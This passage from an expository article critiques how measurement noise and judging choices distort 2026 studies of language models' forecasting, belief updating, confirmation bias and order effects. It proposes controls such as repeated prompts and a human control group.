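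Researchers could test how much the judging matters with little extra work by taking the first study's existing arguments, cutting them off after each step and scoring them with the second study's instructions. If the slopes stayed positive, the kind of evidence would be the more likely reason for the disagreement. If they fell to zero, much of the reported entrenchment would have come from the judge.

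### Other tests from 2026

A tester can measure noise directly by repeating prompts, as Jhang did with a sample. Without this measurement, the test's design determines how much noise can distort the results. Two studies reached different conclusions after adapting the same forecasting experiment, originally designed for people, in which the forecaster sees a series of numbers and predicts the next ones.

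*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) regresses the forecast error on the latest revision, as economists have done with professional forecasters. The slope was negative in all six versions of the series, which the paper interprets as overreaction. But noise in the current forecast pulls this slope down, as it does in the economists' studies. If each forecast has independent noise with variance σ², and V is the variance of the true revisions, a rational forecaster's slope is:

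slope = −σ² / (V + 2σ²)

Noise alone can't push the slope below −0.5, but it can bring it close to that when the forecaster has little reason to revise. If each number in the series is unrelated to the one before and the forecaster knows the average, a rational forecaster never revises. Every recorded revision is then noise, and the slope is −0.5 however small the noise is.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) avoids the problem by regressing forecasts on the latest number in the series, which the researchers know exactly. Noise in the forecasts then adds scatter without biasing the slope. With this method, the most advanced models' forecasts were largely rational. The two studies also used different prompts, so noise may not be the only reason they disagree. Repeating the forecasts in the first study would show how much of its slope could be due to noise.

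Noise can also distort comparisons between ways of reading a model's beliefs. In early rounds of the strategic games studied by Sobotka and colleagues, updates read from a model's internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely, as measured by correlation, than the updates it stated in words. Random error in the stated beliefs lowers that correlation even if the underlying updates are perfect, so some of the gap may come from noisier answers rather than worse reasoning.

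*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for confirmation bias, treats the model's previous answer as its prior and compares the effects of new information that supports this answer and new information that opposes it. If the previous answer was partly random and the next one doesn't repeat the error, the model will seem more willing to change its mind than it is. So independent noise would hide confirmation bias in this test, much as it hides entrenchment in a regression.

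Repeating a question with the evidence in the same order can't show whether the order affects a model's answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) presents the same pieces of evidence in different orders. Placing a strong piece of evidence first had the largest effect on the system with the best Brier score in its group. The effect was about one deciban, enough to change a belief of 50% to about 56% or 44%.

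Noise in human answers matters when researchers use people as the standard. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then predicted each person's second answer from the first answer and a personal profile. Their average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models predicted more frequent but smaller changes than people made, and most models chose the neutral option too often.

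Even a perfect simulation would leave some of that error, because people may change their answers for no lasting reason. People with extreme first answers should also move slightly towards neutral on average, whatever they read. Pohl and colleagues found a slight overall shift towards more balanced views after people read the comments. A control group that answered twice without reading anything would show how much of this shift was regression to the mean, and how accurate we could expect a model to be.
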